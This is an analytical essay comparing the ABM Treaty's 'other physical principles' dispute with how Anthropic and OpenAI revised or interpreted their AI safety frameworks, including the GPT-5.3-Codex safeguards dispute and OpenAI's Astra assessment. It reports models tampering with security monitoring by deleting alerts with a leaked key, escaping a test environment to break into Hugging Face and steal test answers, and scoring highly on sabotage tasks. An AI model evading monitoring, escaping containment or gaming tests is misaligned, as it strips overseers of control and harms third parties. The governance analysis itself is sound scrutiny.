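The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors. On the day of signing, the heads of the two delegations initialled a set of agreed statements, which appear in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972). Under Statement D, if anyone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement under the treaty's amendment procedure.

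Ronald Reagan later began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that critics nicknamed Star Wars. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty authorised the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts and banned only their deployment. American officials had previously given Congress and US allies a stricter interpretation of the treaty.

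Harbour (1989) explains in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that the disagreement that followed was bitter but quite narrow. Everyone accepted that neither country could test an ordinary interceptor in space, that either could test a laser at a fixed site on land, and that deploying a laser would need a new agreement. They disagreed about whether the United States could develop and test a laser or other new device in space.

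Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, thought the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test laser defenses. He read the list of components in Article II as part of the definition, so an ABM system had to consist of the kinds of component that existed in 1972. On this reading, Article V did not cover lasers. Only Statement D did, and it called for limits only after somebody had created a laser system. People called this the broad interpretation because it gave the United States more freedom.

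In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Senator Mitch McConnell (1987) put on the record further arguments that Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had made that year. The staff argued that if Article II already covered future inventions, the treaty's general limits on deployment would have covered them too, and Statement D would have been unnecessary. Article V also banned launchers that reload rapidly but not lasers that fire continuously, which suggested that its drafters had only missiles in mind.

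The defenders of the narrow interpretation had better arguments from the text. Harbour points to the comma before "currently consisting of", which makes the list a description of ABM systems in 1972 and not a limit on what can count as one. John Rhinelander, formerly the American delegation's lawyer, observed that the word "currently" would otherwise serve no purpose. Statement D refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", so an ABM system could clearly use new technology. It opens by stating its aim, which is to ensure that both sides fulfil their existing obligation not to deploy, so any repetition of that obligation seems deliberate.

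The negotiating records were less clear. In August 1971 the White House had told the American delegation to seek a ban on testing futuristic mobile systems, while leaving room to test lasers on land. The Americans proposed a draft that explicitly covered "other devices". The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov offered simpler wording and agreed, when asked, that it meant "any type of present or future components". His answer seems close to decisive evidence that the two sides agreed to cover future systems, but Soviet negotiators went on objecting to such limits for months, and the Republican staff treated these objections as proof that they had never agreed. Harbour attributes the objections to the unsettled question of lasers on land and to a Soviet fear that a vague ban might cover ordinary air defences. She concedes that the record contains ambiguities. Each side had been trying to learn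 about the other's research without revealing its own.

Official statements from 1972 onward also favoured the narrow interpretation. An American general told the Senate in 1972 that the country could look at futuristic systems "as long as they are fixed and land-based". The Reagan administration's own arms control report for 1984 applied the ban on space-based systems to directed energy, which includes lasers. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the Senate's debates, the later practice and the secret negotiating record, and concluded that Sofaer was wrong about all three. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, Sofaer conceded that his review of the Senate record had been "incomplete" but stood by his account of the negotiations.

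Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, saw a practical danger the day after McFarlane's broadcast. In his *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, he called the legal question ambiguous. He noted that the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that the accusation relied on the general intent of the whole treaty. If the United States read sentences in isolation when it wanted to test lasers, it could expect the Soviet Union to do the same. Nitze still supported Sofaer in public in 1987, when most of the other American negotiators did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

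Reagan never acted on the broad interpretation. In *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a White House directive issued five days after the broadcast, he called it "fully justified" but moot because the programme would stay within the stricter limits. Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond them. In July 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation. *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) quotes the administration's letter to the Senate, which said the bans in Article V applied "without regard to the technology utilized".

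### What a promise to talk leaves open

Statement D is about as close as a real agreement has come to the view that new inventions need new agreements. Almost everyone accepted that, under it, neither country could deploy a new kind of defence until both had agreed on limits. But it didn't make clear what they could do in the meantime, and they argued about that for eight years.

The interim rule also affects whether the talks can succeed, because whichever side likes it has little reason to replace it. If the United States could test lasers in space during the talks, it could develop them for ten years and then negotiate with a nearly finished weapon. If it couldn't, the Soviet Union could stop the programme by never agreeing to anything.

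Even the ban on deployment was open to some doubt. Sofaer's 1987 study described, but did not adopt, a third possible interpretation that would let a country deploy the new systems as well. The Republican staff worried that the Soviet Union might claim a right to deploy a laser on land once it had discussed the matter, even without American consent. Statement D contained both "subject to discussion" and "subject to agreement", which are very different promises.

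Suppose Larkfield adds a sentence to its pledge, promising to consult outside experts whenever a model shows a dangerous ability that the pledge doesn't describe. The pledge would then cover the con artist model, but Larkfield could still release it on the first day of the consultation. If Larkfield had to wait for the experts' approval, an expert who disliked AI could block the release indefinitely. The added sentence is still better than nothing, because Larkfield couldn't claim that it has nothing to discuss.

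The ABM Treaty ended without a new agreement. By 2001 George W. Bush wanted to test defences that the treaty prohibited. He first sought Russia's approval and then gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Because he withdrew instead of reinterpreting the text to allow the tests, Russia knew that the treaty's limits would no longer bind the United States. But Russia also lost the protection it had bargained for.

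### Anthropic replaces its text

An AI company can change its commitment without asking anyone. OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has already rewritten its own policy.

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. GovAI traces an exception to the promise through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent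 safeguards. It would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

A footnote contained an exception that made the promise weaker than it looked. GovAI's researchers think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression.

Version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic still commits, whatever its rivals do, to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The old policy required later models to be protected against theft by hostile states, but the new one only recommends this to the whole industry. It also no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and would cost it about the same.

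Anthropic replaced the old requirements with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals in areas such as security and alignment, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. In principle, Anthropic could conclude in a report that the industry's risks are unacceptably high and that it will continue anyway.

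Anthropic's third reason for the change, after the ambiguous thresholds and the unhelpful political climate, was that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards the highest levels seemed to require. The research organisation RAND had called its top standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

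According to GovAI, the company also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger enormous costs, a company has an incentive not to declare it, and the public gets a misleading picture of the risk.

Version 3.0 probably wasn't a response to anything unforeseen, though. The ambiguity of the thresholds did surprise Anthropic, but the escape clause shows that the company had already thought about careless rivals, and it has acknowledged that it always expected the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would step in by then, and they didn't. Anthropic was disappointed about a problem it had foreseen, much as Hungary was in its complaint about the economics of its dams. The argument that nobody had considered the matter is therefore little help to Anthropic, which needs to argue instead that a promise had become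 unwise to keep.

Anthropic has revised the text several times since, but none of the changes restored the old commitment. According to Anthropic, version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This gives somebody other than management a little more power over how Anthropic applies the policy, but it doesn't give the trust control over amendments. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the July revision dealt with the threshold for automated research.

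### Is it still a pledge?

One objection is that a promise is supposed to bind people even when they would rather not keep it. If Larkfield can delete its pledge when it wants to release a hacking model, the pledge never restrained Larkfield and only described its plans.

The timing of version 3.0 gives this complaint some force. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold, along with the written safety case it would have required. The new Risk Reports may contain much of the same information, so the practical loss was probably small. But the timing is also consistent with a company trying to escape a duty just before it applied.

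Anthropic has a better case on the pause commitment. GovAI found that version 3.0 did not lower any of the safeguards already in place. Anthropic gave up requirements that did not yet apply, and says it wanted to do so before reaching the levels where they would. Amending early is fairer than amending during a crisis, when the company already knows which product it would have to withhold, but it also means that no one got to see whether Anthropic would have met the requirements.

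Some critics regard this as a broken promise. Whether they are right depends on what Anthropic had promised. If it promised to follow whatever policy was in force and to publish any changes, it kept its word, since it had always said the policy would develop. If it promised the world that it would not build certain models without certain safeguards, publishing a new policy could not release it from that promise, any more than a borrower can cancel a debt by issuing a statement. GovAI reports that some people believe the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. The documents support both readings to some extent, and Anthropic is partly to blame for that.

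GovAI defends the change by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and explain why. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to prefer it, because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

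This seems right as a comparison between amending a pledge and misreading it. If Anthropic had kept the old wording but read "catastrophic" more narrowly than everyone else did, outsiders would have had a reassuring text and no protection. With an open amendment, they at least know the protection is gone. But that doesn't mean the amendment was justified. GovAI's researchers also say they never expected Anthropic to pause, which is one reason they mind the change less than others do. Their low expectations help to excuse this amendment, but they also make the next commitment harder to believe.

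A pledge that a company can rewrite can still restrain the company until it does so. Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological requests to comply with its ASL-3 standard, and it kept them. Publicly abandoning a promise also damages a company's reputation, as the loss of trust reported by the researchers shows. This restraint is weakest when the temptation to break the pledge is greatest, because a company will accept more embarrassment for a more valuable model.

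### An agreement with one party

Companies' amendments are not really agreements. When the United States reinterpreted the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union objected, and Harbour notes that the objection had some legal weight because silence might have counted as acceptance. A hospital's objection to Larkfield's new pledge has no effect. The people the pledge protects can't meet to approve a revision, and most of them have never heard of Larkfield.

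The difference is smaller than it appears, since a state can often withdraw from a treaty unilaterally, as the United States did under Bush. A company's amendment resembles that kind of withdrawal more than a renegotiation. But the United States had to give Russia six months' notice and state its reasons, and Russia was then free of its own obligations. Larkfield can amend its commitment immediately, and doing so frees only rivals who promised restraint because Larkfield had. GovAI similarly fears that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its revision as an excuse to weaken theirs without also adopting its new reports.

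This matters most for the gap that the con artist model exposed. Two states can fairly leave a question open until both agree, because each can refuse. But only Larkfield can end the delay here, and it is free to sell the model in the meantime. Larkfield could fairly say that its old pledge leaves the question of fraud open. It would be more convincing if it held the model back until it had published an answer, which it could do quickly if the answer were easy.

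## Can the stated reasons narrow a duty? The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the danger at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in one column of a table and the duty in another. The danger arises only if a model can also work alone for long periods, but the duty doesn't include that condition. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment in February 2026 depends largely on whether its reason for the duty also limits the duty.

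GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, writes and runs software and can work through long tasks while a user watches or corrects it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the preset marks on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

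The clearest improvement was on the cyber range, a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 8 (53%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

### The row and the entry

For each capability level, the framework's table lists a threshold, the "associated risk of severe harm", and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

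The risk column for this level describes two dangers. One is that attackers could launch far more attacks than defenders can handle. The other is that the model itself could get around OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or its monitoring. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, that ability could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

The safeguards column requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft, guard against misuse "for external deployment", and contribute to better cyberdefence. It also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) "for large-scale internal deployment". The column doesn't mention autonomy. The High rows for biology and AI self-improvement don't require misalignment safeguards, so OpenAI presumably added them here because of the danger from the model itself.

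Long-range autonomy is listed in a separate table of Research Categories. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms behind the High thresholds, including tricking people where necessary. Under "Potential response", the entry calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. The report sets out how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk remains, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses it.

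Taken alone, that sentence applies to every High model, autonomous or not. But OpenAI lists it as a response to long-range autonomy, so it is more naturally read as applying only to models that have this ability and are also High in some category. The word "potential" makes it doubtful whether the entry binds OpenAI to anything yet.

### The note and the complaint

Near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

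OpenAI saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy or a tendency to sabotage its developer's work. But it admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. OpenAI also monitored its staff's use of Codex, but conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment because it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. So if the duty did apply, the monitoring alone didn't satisfy it.

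The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

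OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. Its spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

Nolan's article presented the alleged violation as part of the model's release, but the disputed item concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its training and manage its deployment, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Any breach therefore probably began before 5 February, and delaying the release would not have prevented it. Even under the strictest reading of the item, OpenAI could have sold the model to customers if it had limited its own use. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", though OpenAI doesn't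 seem to have argued that its internal use was small.

### What the row meant

A beach sign that reads "These rocks are slippery when wet. Keep off." ordinarily forbids climbing on dry rocks too, because "when wet" limits the reason and not the instruction. The cybersecurity row has the same structure, so a reader who goes by the wording should side with the critics. OpenAI knew how to limit a safeguard, since it limited one to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment, but it limited neither to autonomous models. A shorter version of the table on OpenAI's website also mentions autonomy under the risk but not beside the safeguard.

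OpenAI could object that "in conjunction with" makes no difference if the safeguards are always required, which would violate the canon that every phrase should have a purpose. But the phrase would still explain what OpenAI was worried about. The canon is a bigger problem for OpenAI's own reading, because the entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment report on any model that is both autonomous and High. If the cybersecurity item covers only autonomous models, it adds little. OpenAI could reply that the cybersecurity item is firmer, because the autonomy entry is only "potential".

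The framework's appendix on misalignment is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists claims the company can use to show that a model meets the High standard for misalignment safeguards. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the appendix suggests supporting it with tests of long-range autonomy. This makes sense if the duty applies to every High cyber model and OpenAI can satisfy it by showing that a particular model isn't autonomous. If the duty applied only to autonomous models, no model it covered could satisfy it this way. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it is the best evidence in the text for either side.

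OpenAI's best textual argument is that the framework tells it to identify the plausible ways a risk could come about in a particular deployment, and then find safeguards for each. The column heading also calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and "guidelines". If a model without autonomy can't cause the second danger, a misalignment safeguard has nothing to prevent.

Calvin was too confident that the text was unambiguous. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed and mostly critical review on the website AI Lab Watch, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. A footnote added that the safeguards might be required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was unclear. The reviewer called OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety and had no reason to invent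 an excuse for it. The ambiguity was therefore real, although the critics' reading fits the framework as a whole better. Resolving the remaining doubt against OpenAI, which drafted the text, would also favour the critics, but only as a tie-breaker.

A reader who cares most about purpose has more sympathy for OpenAI. If the rocks are dry, keeping people off them achieves nothing. OpenAI was worried about a model that could quietly disable its monitoring systems, and a model that hacks well but loses track of its task after an hour probably couldn't do this. A purpose can make a rule narrower than its words, as in Bray's squirrel example, and here the framework states the purpose in the same row as the duty, so readers don't have to guess it or accept one the company thought of later.

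But that argument works only if the model lacks autonomy. The safeguard is meant to protect OpenAI's ability to notice dangerous models, so it would be strange to wait until OpenAI had noticed one before putting the safeguard in place. Building safeguards also takes time, so if OpenAI starts only after a model has proved autonomous, it will already be running that model internally without them. OpenAI partly accepted this point when it said in the system card that it needed to improve its internal safeguards before more capable systems arrived.

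One of the cyber range results shows why the purpose is hard to apply here. In a scenario about evading detection, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the mistake and marked the scenario as failed, and the model kept trying similar methods without success. The result shows that the model already had some skill at tampering with monitoring, which is half of the combination OpenAI feared. It isn't evidence of misalignment, because the model was pursuing the goal of the test.

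People who defer to the author would accept OpenAI's explanation, and it may well be true. It fits the risk column and the independent reviewer's footnote. It also meets some of the conditions that the Supreme Court set in *Kisor* for deferring to an agency's reading of its own rule, because the text was ambiguous and OpenAI stated its position officially. But OpenAI published the explanation on the day it benefited from it, with no drafting memo or earlier statement to support it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI already held this interpretation in 2025 or adopted it in 2026.

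The fourth view, that an unforeseen capability calls for a new agreement, does little to clarify what the row means, because OpenAI had foreseen the combination of hacking and autonomy. Someone who holds this view could still object to OpenAI's procedure, since the company could have revised the text before using the model widely if it wanted a narrower duty. But a revision published on 4 February would have removed the alleged breach without making anyone safer, because the same staff would have used the same model with the same monitoring.

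### Clarifying a duty on the day it applies

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it doesn't follow that it was entitled to settle the question when it did.

OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for the timing. People rarely examine a clause closely until they have to apply it, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model this row applied to. OpenAI also disclosed the problem in the system card instead of privately adopting the narrow reading. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke its framework, acknowledges that enforcing the law here would punish the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

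The excuse is weaker than it looks, though. AI Lab Watch publicly pointed out the ambiguity in April 2025. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and it spent months preparing safeguards against outside hackers for this release. Somebody working on those safeguards must have read the row, where the misalignment item is directly below the one on misuse.

The note also fits poorly with the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High was "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would have assumed that OpenAI had applied every safeguard in the row. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, notes that the qualification doesn't appear until page 29.

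OpenAI could have clarified the duty more fairly by following the stricter reading for GPT-5.3-Codex, announcing that it had meant something narrower, and applying the narrower rule from the next model onward. It would then have gained nothing from the ambiguity, and outsiders would have had less reason to doubt its account of what it had meant.

Anthropic did something like this in the same month, when it published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model hadn't crossed the research threshold. OpenAI's Noam Brown criticised Anthropic for reaching that conclusion in an ad hoc way, and Mowshowitz thought Brown had a point. Calvin replied that the criticism applied at least as strongly to OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy. Calvin seems right, because both companies relied on judgment where their tests couldn't settle the question, but only Anthropic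 also produced a sabotage report.

Following the stricter reading might have been harder for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic had to write a report, whereas OpenAI would have needed safeguards good enough to pass one, and it had said that its monitoring wasn't good enough. It might have had to restrict its engineers' use of its best coding model until it had built better safeguards. That would have hurt a company competing to sell coding tools, probably badly, but it also gave OpenAI a strong motive to prefer the narrow reading.

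### A condition that nobody can measure

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the duty applies only to High cyber models with long-range autonomy. On that reading, OpenAI had to find out whether GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it had no robust way to do so.

The available evidence was mixed. OpenAI reported that the model was the first to coordinate an attack reliably over unstable connections, which took a lot of guessing, waiting and recovering from failure. It described the cyber range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". In tests before release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult security problems over tens of hours. On TerminalBench, the proxy OpenAI named, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, up from 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI hadn't said what score would indicate long-range autonomy, so it was unclear whether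 77.3% was reassuring.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the security company Irregular, which tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks in which a model must plan, choose between routes and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue. OpenAI's definition requires a model to carry out an entire High-level attack without direction, and a model that keeps asking for hints probably can't do that. So OpenAI may well have been right about the model, though TerminalBench alone was a poor reason to think so.

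Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.3-Codex but a much greater ability to sabotage AI research when told to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tasks, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. These were short tasks in a simplified setting, and Apollo didn't test whether the model could hide what it had done. Still, Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, as OpenAI's argument for not needing the safeguards did.

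Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI can't rule out long-range autonomy, it must treat the model as having it. He slightly overstates what OpenAI conceded. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but its experts had concluded from weaker evidence that the model lacked it, and the framework lets them use their judgment. His comparison with cybersecurity is harder to answer. On OpenAI's own reading, the duty depends on both abilities, yet OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, and as lacking long-range autonomy because it hadn't seen that demonstrated.

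The model had crossed preset thresholds for hacking but none for autonomy, where OpenAI had not set any. OpenAI could cite this to defend treating the two differently. But if the company must act cautiously only when a model crosses a preset threshold, a capability without a test will never trigger caution, however dangerous it may be. OpenAI could then avoid the duty indefinitely by never finishing the test.

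OpenAI had known about this difficulty from the beginning. Autonomy was a tracked category in the 2023 framework, and OpenAI moved the long-range part of it to the Research Categories in 2025 because its account of the danger wasn't mature enough. OpenAI said at the time that it was working on evaluations for those categories, but ten months later it still had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy. If OpenAI meant the duty to depend on long-range autonomy, it made a firm requirement depend on something it knew it couldn't yet measure well. That is possible, but it would be odd drafting, which is another reason to doubt that the narrow meaning was settled in 2025.

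Doubt about whether a condition like this is met should generally count against the company, because it chose the condition, benefits if the condition isn't met, and is the only party in a position to build the test. Otherwise, the duty applies only after a model has shown its autonomy, possibly by causing the harm the duty was supposed to prevent. Counting doubt against the company means it has to take precautions that may prove unnecessary, but it can resolve the doubt by developing a good test, and it has less reason to leave that test unfinished.

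This rule can be too strict. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability in every possible circumstance, so a company that had to do so would owe every duty all the time. It would be more workable to require good evidence of a kind the company had named in advance. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI might have met that requirement by announcing beforehand that it would consider a model to lack long-range autonomy if the model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench and needed prompting to finish shorter attacks. It could then have put these results in a safeguards report under "Lack of Autonomous Capability" and explained their limits frankly.

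In that case, both readings of the row would have required almost the same thing of OpenAI. On the critics' reading, OpenAI would have used the evidence to satisfy the duty, and on its own reading, to show that the duty didn't apply. The remaining difference is that, on the critics' reading, OpenAI would have had to write down its case, including the weak points, in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess.

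### What would settle the dispute

Records from 2025 could settle what OpenAI intended. Its account would be much more convincing if an early draft of the row contained the condition about autonomy, or if the Safety Advisory Group discussed that condition when approving the text. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so there should also be a record of its discussion of GPT-5.3-Codex. That record would show whether anyone raised the stricter reading before the release and how the group assessed the evidence on autonomy.

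A reliable test of long-range autonomy, run on the same model, would not show which reading of the row is right, or whether OpenAI had enough evidence in February to make the decision it did. If the model failed, OpenAI could say that the missing safeguards had made no practical difference. If it passed, OpenAI would have been in breach on either reading.

Only a court could authoritatively decide what the row means under SB 53, and none has. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a company releases a model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the Midas Project revived its complaint in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The group argued that a model that could do this clearly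 had long-range autonomy.

A ruling on the disputed item might now matter mainly for OpenAI's past conduct. The company's framework under the California law is now the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no equivalent item. It covers loss of control over a model in a separate set of tiers, most of which OpenAI describes as "exploratory".

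## When is a threshold crossed, and what must stop? OpenAI's Astra

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about what OpenAI had to do once it treated the model as High; nobody objected to that treatment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide both whether a model had reached the next level, Critical, and what to do if it had. The Preparedness Framework lists a single response for a model at Critical in cybersecurity: OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

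A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with tools but no human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a general goal. A model might meet only the first condition if it could produce exploits for dozens of systems but couldn't plan an attack, or only the second if it found one ingenious way into a well-defended bank.

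### The July breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. According to Nolan, they were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that OpenAI didn't find out until a week later.

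The better reading is that the framework covered the unreleased model, because the duty at Critical applies during development and would have little effect if coverage usually began with deployment. But this isn't obvious from the text. OpenAI's scope clause is about deployments, including agents that it deploys only internally. Calvin, the Encode lawyer, called this an "internally deployed model", but it was being tested, not used for OpenAI's work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later separated research, where it trains and tests models in sealed environments, from internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work. If the framework makes the same distinction, it covered the unreleased model only through a looser clause, under which OpenAI selects a version of a model for coverage during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest severe risk.

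Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on "a plain reading" the models had reached Critical. They had worked on their own over a weekend, tried different ways to get in and combined several zero-day exploits. Calvin thought the same of the unreleased model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

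Johnston conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute. It might require a model to break into the kernel, the core of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the exploits in the breach were that severe. But the phrase appears only in the first condition, and the breach fits the second better. OpenAI cited the attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The breach probably also counts as "novel", because the framework's risk column gives attacks with new zero-days as an example of novel operations.

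The critics have difficulty showing that the models' targets were "hardened". It is unclear how well defended Hugging Face was. The models also escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called that environment "flawed and exploitable" in a lawsuit. If he is right, the escape is weaker evidence that the models could defeat a hardened target.

OpenAI could also point out that the threshold refers to "a model", whereas the attack involved two models and, according to Bonta's office, hundreds of agents. The number of agents shouldn't matter. When OpenAI later tested whether its model Astra had reached Critical, it let Astra use up to 64 subagents, so it evidently counts subagents as part of the model. Two different models working together, as with Larkfield's pair, are harder to count as "a model".

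OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical. Two weeks later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. That assessment is plausible for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of breaking through software like that in the company's own systems, in which Sol defeated one of 22 targets and Astra ten. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra 86.

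But Sol was the weaker of the two models in the breach. OpenAI's August and September announcements contain no separate assessment of the stronger one. According to Forlini, OpenAI has since deactivated that model, which is a complete halt unless the company uses the same training for a successor. Without an assessment, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI thought its pledge required the deactivation.

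### Four weeks with Astra

OpenAI says Astra took no part in the breach. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. It announced this the next day, together with stricter security and monitoring. Of its internal activities involving Astra, it paused only those that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

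In a fuller account on 18 August, OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many other workloads were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. At that point it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers.

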